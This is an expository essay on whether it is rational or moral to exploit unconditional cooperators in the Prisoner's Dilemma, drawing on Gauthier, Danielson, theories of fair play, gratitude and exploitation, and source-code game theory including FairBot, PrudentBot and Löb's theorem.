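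Philipps says that Danielson defended his rule on moral grounds, though he could have replied that he was only describing what is rational. Danielson asked what a society of Gauthier's conditional cooperators would be like. They would support unconditional cooperators, and because straightforward maximizers would prey on those, they would indirectly support the maximizers too. A society of reciprocal cooperators would push out both groups. Philipps illustrates this with an example he credits to Gauthier, of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat.

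The scores in the table partly support this defence. A defector scores one point more than a conditional cooperator in each game with an unconditional cooperator, and one point less in each game with a conditional one. Defectors therefore do better than conditional cooperators whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. Defectors never do better than reciprocal cooperators, who also get 3 from unconditional cooperators and get 2 from each other.

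But conditional cooperators can get rid of defectors too. Suppose that 40% of a population are unconditional cooperators, 25% are defectors and 35% are conditional cooperators, and that shares change as before. The defectors grow to about 28%. By then they have reduced the unconditional cooperators so much that their own share starts to fall, and eventually they die out. The final population is about 82% conditional and 18% unconditional cooperators. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, the defectors peak at about 27% and die out sooner, but the unconditional cooperators die out as well. In both cases, every remaining player gets 2.

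Danielson's defence is stronger over longer periods. Reciprocal cooperators keep unconditional cooperators rare, which stops them from drifting into a majority and letting defectors back in.

Even so, the defence treats unconditional cooperators only as food for defectors and leaves out what happens to the unconditional cooperators themselves. Their average score in the example starts at 1.5 among conditional cooperators and at 0.8 among reciprocal ones. Philipps thought the argument seems reasonable only when it is about rabbits. He restated it as advice to eliminate careless people so that profiteers lose their income, and then as advice to get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack.

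People have used similar arguments in earnest. Philipps mentions Jeremy Bentham, who defended usury in the late 18th century on the grounds that usurers shake people out of their sluggishness and teach them to look after themselves. German liberals got the criminal penalties for usury abolished, and the criminal code of 1871 originally did not mention it, but legislators soon added it. Bentham's argument and Danielson's both excuse harm to vulnerable people by pointing to a benefit for society, although Bentham wanted to keep the predators for the good they did, while Danielson's rule would remove them along with their prey.

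Philipps also questioned whether Danielson's rule is more rational than Gauthier's. A player known to exploit people gives others good reason to distrust him, and bargaining with every customer takes time. He cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, whose customers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price without haggling. This policy was very profitable, although Weber says the stores first adopted it for religious and moral reasons.

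### Can players tell how others are disposed to act?

Two players who follow the same rule may each wait for the other to move. *No Place to Hide*, a short 1996 article, discusses how the philosophers Danielson and Campbell tried to solve what it calls Gauthier's coherence problem.

Two conditional cooperators can follow their rule either by both cooperating or by both defecting. Philipps thought that they could easily settle on cooperation, because either of them can safely cooperate first and the other will follow. Two reciprocal cooperators can't do this, because a player who commits itself to cooperating first becomes an unconditional cooperator in the other's eyes, and the other will exploit it.

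Philipps suggested that two players with the same rule cooperate by default when the rule doesn't tell them what to do. Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version. Without a default of this kind, the last entry in the table would be 1 instead of 2, and reciprocal cooperators would do better than conditional ones only while unconditional cooperators outnumbered reciprocal ones. As the unconditional cooperators disappeared, reciprocal cooperators would dwindle too.

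Players may also be unable to fully know each other's dispositions. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency is logically inconsistent. For example, a conditional cooperator, whose rule is to make the same move as the other player, might meet a contrarian, whose rule is to make the opposite move. The first rule requires their moves to match and the second requires them to differ, so at least one player must mispredict the other or break its own rule.

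*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* also rejects the suggestion that people evolved visible signs of their dispositions, such as an honest face. If cooperators rely on a physical sign, anyone who has the sign and defects gets 3 from them. Defectors with the sign then become more common until it is no longer evidence of a disposition to cooperate. The paper does offer a consistent model of partial transparency that produces conditional cooperation, so its criticism is compatible with Gauthier's view that people are translucent. But he would still need to explain why people's dispositions remain visible when they could gain so much by hiding them.

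### Is constrained maximization an equilibrium?

An equilibrium is a set of strategies such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. If two constrained maximizers are about to cooperate, either of them could gain by defecting, so their cooperation isn't an equilibrium of that game.

Defenders of Gauthier can reply that the real choice is between dispositions. No strategy in the table gets more than 2 against a conditional cooperator, so two conditional cooperators are in equilibrium if only the four listed strategies are available. But the table doesn't include a mimic that looks exactly like a conditional cooperator and then defects, which would get 3. So whether constrained maximization is an equilibrium depends on whether people can successfully fake the disposition.

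Even if mimics are impossible, the argument doesn't support only Gauthier's rule, because two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium, and so are two reciprocal cooperators. In a later survey of the field, Danielson wrote that in his 1992 book he had expected ethics to solve problems that game theory considers impossible, including cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms, writing later in the 1990s, expected less. Danielson now described the task as choosing between many strategies that are each in equilibrium, which he thought harder than looking for the best one.

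Another problem with Gauthier's argument is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that it isn't rational to act on. If a rich eccentric offered you a fortune to take a pill that would make you want to give your coat to the next person who said good morning, you should probably take the pill. But when your neighbour said good morning the next day, you would already have the money, and giving away the coat would gain you nothing.

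Gauthier's case is somewhat different, because other people cooperate with you only if they expect you to keep your side of the bargain, whereas the eccentric paid you just for taking the pill. If people can predict each other well, those who keep their side will do better. Lewis and his opponents would disagree about whether this makes it rational to keep your side once others have made their prediction. Whoever is right, Gauthier's argument gives you no reason to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, which was Danielson's objection.

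### Cooperators who compete

Danielson compared fixed rules in the 1992 tournaments, but later studied players whose behaviour follows from how much they care about each other. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) starts from Levine's argument that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments. How people treat someone also seems to depend on how altruistic they think that person is.

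Concern that varies in this way avoids the problem with fixed concern, which makes you cooperate even with defectors if it is strong enough. If you count an apparent altruist's points as worth 0.6 of your own and a defector's as worth nothing, cooperating with the altruist is worth 3.2 to you and defecting is worth 3, so you cooperate with him but still defect against the defector. Economists call such preferences reciprocal, which is confusing here because people who have them may cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, while Danielson's reciprocal cooperator of 1992 exploits him.

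The economists Sethi and Somanathan had found that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive evolution, and conjectured that fewer would survive if they competed with each other. Danielson tested this by simulating populations whose members had different reciprocal preferences and played a variety of games. Reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best level of cooperation. Some populations raced towards what he calls the "moral high ground", and others went through unstable cycles. When he built in mechanisms for reciprocity, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

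These hierarchies are awkward for Danielson's earlier position, since he had defended exploitation as a way of eliminating unconditional cooperators and the defectors who depend on them. In the later simulations, reciprocating players could also exploit each other. Danielson concluded that we should expect such interactions to be complex, suboptimal and resistant to change.

### People with nothing to withhold

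Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates because other people would otherwise refuse to cooperate with him. This gives him no reason to be decent to unconditional cooperators, who never refuse, or to people whose refusal wouldn't leave him worse off.

In the example of Bill and Rose's caps, Rose has so far needed Bill to hand his over. If she were strong enough to take it without anyone else finding out, she would get 3 by taking it and only 2 by exchanging caps. Bill can't offer her anything better than she can get by force, so Gauthier's argument gives her no reason not to take his cap, however much he would suffer. Future people and most animals are in Bill's position, since they can't refuse to cooperate with us in any way that we would notice.

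People who are easily deceived are in a similar position. In the earlier calculation, half the population were constrained maximizers, and they misjudged straightforward maximizers two times in ten. If that rises to four times in ten, constrained maximizers average 1.25 and straightforward maximizers 1.4. A selfish person should now pretend to be constrained and then cheat, so on this view what you owe people depends partly on how good they are at spotting liars.

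Gauthier tried to rule out some of this mistreatment with what he called the Lockean proviso. It forbids people, before they bargain, to make themselves better off by making others worse off than those others would have been without any interaction. By this standard, Rose may not take Bill's cap, because he would have kept it if he had never met her. But the proviso is meant for people who intend to cooperate, and Rose doesn't need Bill's cooperation. If she cares only about her own gain, she has no reason to accept it.

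She might also ask why she should be bound by a bargain that never took place. A man dying of thirst in a desert would agree to pay almost anything for a glass of water, but this doesn't mean he owes anyone a fortune when he's at home next to a tap. Gauthier needs to explain why the agreement he imagines is binding when other hypothetical agreements aren't, and he can't appeal to its fairness, because Rose may not care about fairness.

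Many people will also feel that Gauthier gives the wrong reason for treating others well. If Rose robs Bill, the obvious complaint is that she has harmed him. In Gauthier's theory, Bill's loss matters only because he would have insisted on a rule against robbery, and because people who break such rules miss out on cooperation. Robbing him is therefore, in this theory, a mistake about her own interests.

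In Gauthier's defence, he was trying to give even a completely selfish person a reason to behave well, and it's hard to see how he could do that without appealing to that person's interests. He also expected people who gain from working together to grow fond of each other, as the members of an orchestra might. If Rose is fond of Bill, she has another reason to leave him his cap. But Gauthier had hoped for a reason that didn't depend on how she happens to feel.

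## What is owed to someone who cooperates unconditionally: fair play, gratitude and exploitation

Gauthier and Danielson tried to work out how Rose should treat Bill by considering only her interests. Most moral philosophers would start by asking whether Bill has a claim on her. Suppose Bill gives his cap to everyone he plays with, and would do so even if he knew they would keep theirs, and Rose knows this. She gets 3 and he gets 0 if she keeps her cap, but they get 2 each if she gives it to him. She might owe him the cap because it is unfair to benefit from other people's restraint without showing any yourself, because she ought to be grateful, or because keeping it would exploit him.

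### Fair play

The legal philosopher Hart (1955), in *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?* (a French translation of his "Are There Any Natural Rights?"), argued that if people have any moral rights, they have an equal right to be free. He also argued that people can acquire obligations without promising anything. When people limit their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which you have only if the enterprise is just and you have voluntarily accepted its benefits.

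Suppose a village agrees to stop watering lawns during a drought, and one resident waters his at night. He benefits from the water his neighbours save and keeps a freedom they have given up. According to Pomona College's course notes *Hart on Natural Rights*, Hart thought that the duty to share such a restriction, unlike a promise, doesn't have to be voluntary, because it makes people's freedom equal again.

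In a village of several hundred people, nobody will stop saving water because one man waters his lawn. His neighbours' cooperation doesn't depend on his, so under the prudent rule he should go on watering. If there is a duty of fair play, he should stop, because the duty can make it wrong to take advantage of people's cooperation even when they would have cooperated anyway. The duty also protects a neighbour who would save water even if nobody else did, since for Hart it depends on whether people have kept to the rules, whatever their motives.

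Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rejects the principle of fair play. He imagines that some of your neighbours find a public address system and put all 365 adults in the area on a rota. Each is to spend one day a year playing records, telling stories and reading the news. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to take it, because you might prefer keeping your day to having the broadcasts.

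We could add that you must gain more from the benefits than you lose by doing your share. Nozick still objects that you might benefit far less than everyone else yet have to give up a whole day, or that you might want the neighbours to try a different project and not wish to support this one. But Rose can't raise either objection, because she would gain as much from an exchange of caps as Bill would and has no other project to propose.

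Another of Nozick's examples is harder to answer. You may not give me a book I didn't ask for and then take money from me to pay for it. You have even less claim to the money if you throw books into people's houses for the exercise. But Bill isn't demanding anything. Nozick's main concern was whether a group may force people to do their share, but Rose might be wrong to keep her cap even if nobody may take it from her.

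It matters more whether she has accepted Bill's cap or merely received it. Normally she could hand it back, and they would have 1 each. In the game she can't, because she gets his cap whichever move she makes. She has accepted it in Rawls's sense only if she chose to play against Bill knowing what he would do.

Even then, a single round in which only one person gives is hardly a joint enterprise. Bill and Rose have no shared rules, and Bill would have given her the cap even if nobody had ever exchanged caps before. If the people of their town had a custom of exchanging caps, Rose would benefit from something that many people keep going, and she would owe her own cap in return. But she would owe it just as much to someone who cooperated only on condition that she did. So fair play can protect unconditional cooperators who take part in a practice, but it gives Bill no claim if he gives Rose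 a cap outside any such practice.

### Gratitude

You can owe gratitude to a single person, even for a benefit that nobody asked for. If a stranger pulls you out of a river, you should be grateful to him even though the two of you have never followed any rules together.

Seneca thought that a benefit consists in the giver's intention and not in the thing he gives. On this view, what Rose owes depends on why Bill gives away his cap. If he wants her to be warm, she should be grateful to him. If he is clearing out a cupboard, or trying to annoy the brother who bought him the cap, she can be glad that she has it but owes him no thanks. A Bill who cooperates on principle, without thinking about Rose in particular, is somewhere in between. It doesn't seem to matter much that he would have done the same for anyone. Blood donors don't choose who gets their blood, and patients are still right to be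 grateful to them. (A cooperator that isn't a person raises separate questions.)

Rose plans to keep her cap because she is sure that she will get his. If she is sure enough to act on that, she can also take his kindness into account, even if she objects that the players move at the same time and so she has nothing to be grateful for when she chooses.

It's less clear that gratitude requires her to give back as much as she got. Kant thought that no return could cancel the debt, because the benefactor acted first, when he owed nothing. Seneca was suspicious of people who hurry to repay, since they seem unwilling to be in anyone's debt. A grateful person can normally choose what to do in return and when. For example, Rose might knit Bill a scarf next winter.

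Rose doesn't have that choice in the game. She can either give Bill her cap now or never give him anything. Thomas Hobbes proposed that someone who receives a gift should at least try to ensure that the giver has no good reason to regret it. Bill had a cap worth 1 to him before they met. If Rose keeps hers, he ends up with 0 and has reason to regret his kindness. A return worth 1 to him would be enough to prevent this, but she can only give him her cap, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to her. So by Hobbes's standard she should cooperate. Outside the game, she could meet the same standard by giving him something worth less to her.

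Gratitude is also a weaker ground than fair play for demanding cooperation in return. Villagers who save water can demand that their neighbour do the same, but many philosophers think that a benefactor can't demand gratitude, although the person who fails to show it behaves badly. If Bill asked for Rose's cap as his due, we might begin to doubt that he had given his own as a gift.

### Exploitation

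So far in this dispute, exploiting someone has meant only defecting while he cooperates. In moral philosophy it usually means taking unfair advantage of him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). Nobody blames a chess player for exploiting a weakness in her opponent's defence. McLachlan (2021) gives the example of asking a stranger for directions, which takes advantage of him without exploiting him. We therefore have to explain what is unfair about keeping both caps.

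Robert Goodin's 1987 account of exploitation fits Bill best. Goodin defines exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". His examples include playing against people who have renounced playing for advantage, who are unfit to play, who are no match for you, or whose grave misfortune gives you the advantage. A kind unconditional cooperator belongs in the first group. Goodin derives this account from a duty to protect the vulnerable, which he thinks we have no matter what made them vulnerable. Rose therefore can't excuse herself by saying that Bill chose to be an unconditional cooperator.

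If Bill is only careless, he hasn't renounced anything, because he is trying to do well for himself and failing. Goodin would then have to ask whether Bill is unfit to play or no match for Rose, and Bill might be neither.

Alan Wertheimer looks at the terms of the deal, and defines a fair price as what goods would fetch in a competitive market where everyone was well informed and nobody was under undue pressure. Bill wouldn't sell his cap for less than 1 and Rose wouldn't pay more than 2, so the market price would lie between the two, though Rose pays nothing. If she bought the cap for 1, Wertheimer might have no complaint, but Goodin could still object to her driving a hard bargain with someone who won't bargain back.

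Rose could reply that she isn't buying anything, because Bill gave her the cap and accepting a gift isn't exploitation. She would be right if Bill wanted her to have two caps, but then the scores would be wrong, because this outcome has his lowest score.

Rose can't use the best-known defence of exploiters either, because Bill ends up worse off than if he had never met her. By contrast, someone who sells water to a lost hiker for $1,000 can say that the hiker is better off than if they had never met. Some philosophers conclude that such a sale can't be worse than no sale, provided that both sides benefit, both consent, nobody else suffers and the seller had no duty to deal with the hiker.

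Some theories of exploitation don't cover Bill. Hillel Steiner thinks that exploitation requires an earlier injustice from which one side gains and the other loses. There was none if Bill is kind by nature, though there may have been if he gives to everyone because a violent father taught him never to refuse. Nicholas Vrousalis thinks that an exploiter enriches himself by getting the other person to treat the exploiter's power as a reason to give way. Bill gives away his cap whatever power Rose has, so she can't exploit him in this sense, however much she gains. But Vrousalis may just have described a different wrong, one that people suffer when they have to give in.

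Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that the exploiter must believe her gains wrong the other person, or be at fault for not believing it. He adds this because he thinks unfair deals are so common that often neither side knows which of them is gaining too much. A prudent player can't claim that kind of ignorance, because she has to know what Bill is like to follow her rule.

How bad it is to defect also depends on what the payoffs represent. When Rose keeps her cap, Bill loses his because he gave it away, and she merely fails to repay him. A prisoner who confesses while his partner stays silent harms the partner by lengthening his sentence, and we can object to that without any theory of exploitation. An answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers reply to readers' questions, similarly distinguishes between passively profiting from someone's mistake and taking advantage of it.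 You may keep enjoying your view if your neighbour wrongly believes he isn't allowed to build in front of it, but you shouldn't provoke someone into a bet she can't win. Rose is more like the homeowner, unless she sought Bill out.

If Bill trusts Rose, she betrays him by keeping her cap, besides being ungrateful or unfair. Annette Baier thought that you can betray only someone who relied on your goodwill, and she described trust as accepting that you are vulnerable to another person's ill will while not expecting any. Bill would give away his cap whatever Rose did, but he may still expect her to be decent.

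Baier also suggested judging a relationship of trust by whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. This test works well for people who cooperate because they believe others will, since they would stop if they knew that Rose was counting on their ignorance. But Bill would keep giving even if Rose explained her plan to him, so their relationship would pass the test even though she would be just as unfair.

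### A vegetable garden and two ice-cream stands

Ines and Paul have neighbouring plots in a communal garden, where the rule is that when one gardener goes away, the neighbour waters both plots. Watering lowers the neighbour's score by 1 and raises the absent gardener's by 2, so the scores are the same as for the caps. In June, Ines asked Paul to water her plot while she looked after her mother in hospital. He did it because he was worried about her, and would have done it even if he had known that she would never return the favour. In August, Paul is away. Ines is about to move to another city, the other gardeners are on holiday, and Paul would blame the heat if his beans died. A prudent player in her position would not water them.

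All three grounds count against staying at home. Ines joined the garden and asked for the help its rule entitled her to, so she owes the same help under the rule. She also owes Paul something for his kindness. And if she stays at home, she gains at the expense of a man who never thought to ask her for a promise. Without the rule, fair play would no longer apply, but the other two grounds would. If Paul had watered her plot only because his sprinkler reached over the fence, she would owe him no gratitude.

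The grounds also differ in what would satisfy them. Suppose Ines breaks her leg and can't carry a watering can. She could do her part under the rule and avoid profiting at Paul's expense by finding someone else to water the beans. But if she paid a teenager to do it and never spoke to Paul again, he might reasonably feel that she hadn't been very grateful.

Maria and Karl sell ice cream on the same beach. Karl owns six other stands. Every April he sets his price at €4, and he never looks at what anyone else charges. If Maria also charges €4, they both do well. If she charges €3, she takes most of his customers and earns even more. If they both charged €3, they would both earn less than at €4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging €4 counts as cooperating, and Karl cooperates unconditionally.

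Maria owes Karl nothing. They aren't in a joint enterprise, and if they had agreed to keep prices high, the agreement would have been unjust to their customers, so Rawls's duty wouldn't apply. She profits from Karl's price, but he didn't set it for her sake. He hasn't renounced playing for advantage, he can look after himself, and ice cream sellers expect their competitors to undercut them. By Wertheimer's standard, a lower price may even be fairer, since it is closer to what a competitive market would produce. If anyone has a claim on Maria, it is her customers, who would prefer that she defect.

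### The moral case against repaying him

Some people who accept everything above about Ines might still doubt that Rose should encourage Bill, because he gives caps to thieves as readily as to decent people. Suppose he will keep doing so as long as he averages at least 1 point per game, which is what he would get by staying at home. He gets 2 from everyone who repays him and nothing from anyone who doesn't, so he will continue if at least half of the people he meets repay him. By repaying Bill, Rose may help to keep him giving caps away and so help to supply the people who rob him, which is an objection Danielson raised against conditional cooperators.

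But if Bill would stop cooperating, he isn't quite an unconditional cooperator. His choice in each game doesn't depend on the other player, but his habit depends on how people have treated him. If he really would keep cooperating whatever happened, Rose couldn't teach him anything by keeping her cap. She would just be helping to ruin him, and he would stop only when he had no caps left to give.

Even if Bill can learn, Rose has better ways of teaching him. She could tell him which people to avoid, or give his cap back after the game and explain why. Someone who wanted only to cure him of his habit would have no reason to keep the extra point.

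Goodin thinks we must not take advantage of disadvantaged people, whatever the cause of their disadvantage. *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) argues that they could then exploit our restraint. A man who knows others will have to treat him gently may take risks he would otherwise avoid, and leave them to bear part of any loss. This hardly matters in the caps example, because Rose gets 2 by repaying Bill and would have had only 1 without him. It would matter more if Bill lent his savings to anyone who asked and then relied on his honest friends to support him.

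Most people would still put some limit on what others may take from Bill. If a man jumps into the sea, regrets it and calls for help, a passing boat owner may perhaps charge him more for a rescue than she could charge someone swept overboard by a wave, but she shouldn't charge him everything he owns. Similarly, Bill's carelessness might justify Rose in giving him a little less than she would give a careful person, but it is hard to see how it could justify leaving him with nothing.

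Bill may also owe something to himself. Kant wrote that someone who makes himself a worm can't complain when people step on him. Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband in everything because she believes this is a woman's proper role. Hill thought her servility was a moral failing because she doesn't properly understand or value her own rights. If Bill gives away his caps because he thinks he deserves less than other people, he would do better to ask for something in return. The objection doesn't apply if he knows he is anyone's equal and is simply generous.

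But this gives Bill a reason to set conditions, and Rose can't use it to justify keeping both caps. The husband in Hill's example isn't entitled to everything his wife will give him. If he has noticed that she never refuses, he has more reason than other husbands to ask what she wants, because she won't tell him unless he asks.

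## FairBot and PrudentBot, 2010 to 2014

In a source-code game, each program can read the other's code, so a programmer can write a player that checks whether its opponent would cooperate even with a defector. Rose could only guess why Bill gives his caps away and what would make him stop. In a source-code game, researchers can define the fair and prudent rules exactly and prove how they play.

### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

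In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore proposed studying players who exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. He was dissatisfied with theories that describe how to play only against people who reason as you do, and compared someone who relies on such a theory to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. Barasz and colleagues quote Binmore's conclusion that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Judged by its own score, an unconditional cooperator plays badly, so by this standard a rational player should be able to take the extra point by defecting. Binmore also rejected cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

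Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used Binmore's idea to defend cooperation. His program, MIRROR, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors all play each other once. Each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each defector, for a total of 13.

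Howard's program consists of a list of instructions followed by the same list in quotation marks. This lets it represent its own full text without an endless series of copies inside copies. The program checks that the opponent's code starts with the quoted text and then repeats it in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. R. Preston McAfee had presented the same solution in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered just before his own paper went to print.

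Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered MIRROR in 2004. As Barasz and colleagues recount, he noted that two copies of it are in equilibrium if the players are people choosing which program to submit. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1 instead of 2, because the other player's copy defects. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. Mimics could upset an equilibrium between Gauthier's constrained maximizers, but not this one, because a program with exactly the same code as MIRROR also makes the same moves.

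However, equilibrium doesn't help us choose between the fair rule and the prudent rule. No opponent can get more than 2 from an unexploitable program. If the program also cooperates with its own copies, a copy gets 2, so nobody gains by submitting something else. Any program with these two properties is therefore in equilibrium with itself, whether or not it cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

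Barasz and colleagues call the copy-matching program CliqueBot. It scores 3 against CooperateBot, as a prudent player would, but only because it defects against everything except its own copies. It also defects against programs that would have cooperated if it had, and against near-copies of itself whose code differs by only a few spaces. Howard remarked that divisions over such small differences also occur in the real world.

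Several people have tried to widen the range of programs that can cooperate with each other. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ in every other way and still cooperate. Nakayama defined a "kinship-recognizing" program that also cooperates with programs similar to itself. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described a more recent tournament in which many entrants used a cruder method, cooperating with any program whose code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this quite makes sense, though he thought it could be better than nothing for a program that has little time to analyse its opponent. The problem is that a defector can include the string too.

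Another approach is to run the opponent's code and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to run the other running itself, and neither ever finishes. Howard got around the problem by giving one program a faster computer. It has time to work out the slower program's move, and it then makes the same move, so a slow program does best by cooperating. This doesn't help two programs that are equally fast. (Later researchers found ways to make such simulations stop.)

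### Löb's theorem

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as Cousin it, posted two puzzles there under the title *AI cooperation in practice*. He had been studying the relevant logic for four days and wasn't sure his answers were right.

The easier puzzle is about a program that searches through all proofs up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it will return 1, and 0 otherwise. The program returns 1, because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955, although its definition seems to allow either result.

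The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and to stronger systems. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so some statements of arithmetic are in effect about what a program does, or about whether a statement has a proof in PA. Let □φ stand for "φ has a proof in PA", and let PA ⊢ φ mean that there is such a proof. Then Löb's theorem is:

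If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if you can prove in PA that φ is true provided it has a proof, then you can prove φ.

By Löb's theorem, you can prove □φ → φ in PA only if you can prove φ. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes that □φ → φ holds for every statement φ. When φ is false, □φ → φ just means that φ has no proof. For example, let φ be "0 = 1". If you could prove in PA that "0 = 1" has no proof, you could also prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, you can't prove its consistency in PA, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

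Cousin it solved the puzzles by following Löb's own proof and adding limits on the length of each proof involved. Without the limits, the argument runs as follows:

1. Construct a statement ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Logicians have a standard technique for making statements refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then "if ψ has a proof, then φ" has a proof as well, because it is equivalent to ψ.
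3. "ψ has a proof" also has a proof, since you can check the proof of ψ step by step and write down the result.
4. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of φ.
5. We assumed that φ is true if it has a proof. So if ψ has a proof, then φ.
6. But this is just what ψ states, so we have proved ψ. By step 5, we have proved φ too.

All six steps can be written out in PA. In Slepnev's puzzle, φ is "the program returns 1". You can see from the program's code that it returns 1 if there is a proof that it does, so □φ → φ has a proof. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof too, and the program finds it if it searches long enough.

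### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It is unexploitable as long as everything provable in PA is true, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will.

Barasz and colleagues, who credit Slepnev with the result, prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so you might expect both to search until they give up. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and let ∧ mean "and".

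1. □A → B, and □B → A. This follows from the code. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates with it, and the same holds the other way round.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). From a proof that both cooperate, you can get a proof that each one does.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This combines lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B as φ, so A ∧ B has a proof. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

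A similar argument can't show that they both defect. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects, so to prove that FairBot 1 defects, you would have to prove that some statement has no proof in PA. Every statement has a proof in an inconsistent system, so this would establish that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem you can't do that in PA.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and they can even use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues mention an extreme case in which two FairBots cooperate although one uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The first of these FairBots is no longer unexploitable, though, because it would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and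 that program would defect.

A real program has to stop searching eventually. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Such a search is far from practical. In the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev guessed that the necessary proof might have a length of about 10,000, so a program trying every possibility would have to check about 2^10,000. A reader estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search proofs up to a length of about 500.

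### What FairBot does with CooperateBot

FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so it defects and gets 1. It finds a very short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, because CooperateBot's code only returns "cooperate". FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 2, when it could have got 3 by defecting.

A natural remedy is to cooperate only if there is a proof that the opponent's move will match your own. Slepnev's harder puzzle was about two programs that do this. It was meant to formalise a rule proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of FairBot's authors, which is to cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Yudkowsky's rule sounds much like the prudent rule. Slepnev used almost the same argument as in the easier puzzle to show that two such programs cooperate.

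But his program also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Against CooperateBot, "our moves match" just means "I cooperate", so the program searches for a proof that it will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. This is the easier puzzle again, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The moves match even though CooperateBot's move doesn't depend on the program's, so proving that two moves match doesn't prove that one depends on the other.

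One reader of the post saw a problem with how the program would play against an unconditional defector. If it defected, the moves would match, so it should be able to prove that they match, and then it would cooperate. Slepnev replied that the program can't use this argument. We know it defects because we trust that its proofs are correct, but if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, let alone that all its proofs are correct. The program therefore finds no proof that the moves match, and defects.

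### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues improved on FairBot by adding a second condition. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these proofs exist:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

CooperateBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot, but it also cooperates with DefectBot, so there is no proof that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets 0. DefectBot never cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against it too, and both get 1.

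FairBot defects against DefectBot, and there is a proof of this in PA+1. So PrudentBot will cooperate with FairBot if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot will cooperate with PrudentBot if there is a proof that PrudentBot cooperates with it. These two facts correspond to line 1 of the proof about two FairBots, and the other four lines then apply as before. Both cooperate and get 2. (Someone working in PA can confirm that the proof in PA+1 exists by checking it step by step, so the condition about DefectBot doesn't interrupt the argument.)

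Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. PA+1 proves that each defects against DefectBot, so whether they cooperate depends only on whether each can find a proof that the other does.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that it defects requires proving that PA contains no such proof. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that DefectBot cooperates, so the proof must assume that PA is consistent. PA+1 has this assumption as an axiom.

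If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would never find a proof that FairBot, or another program like itself, defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both. It would still get 3 from CooperateBot, but only 1 from everyone else, so it would score no better than DefectBot.

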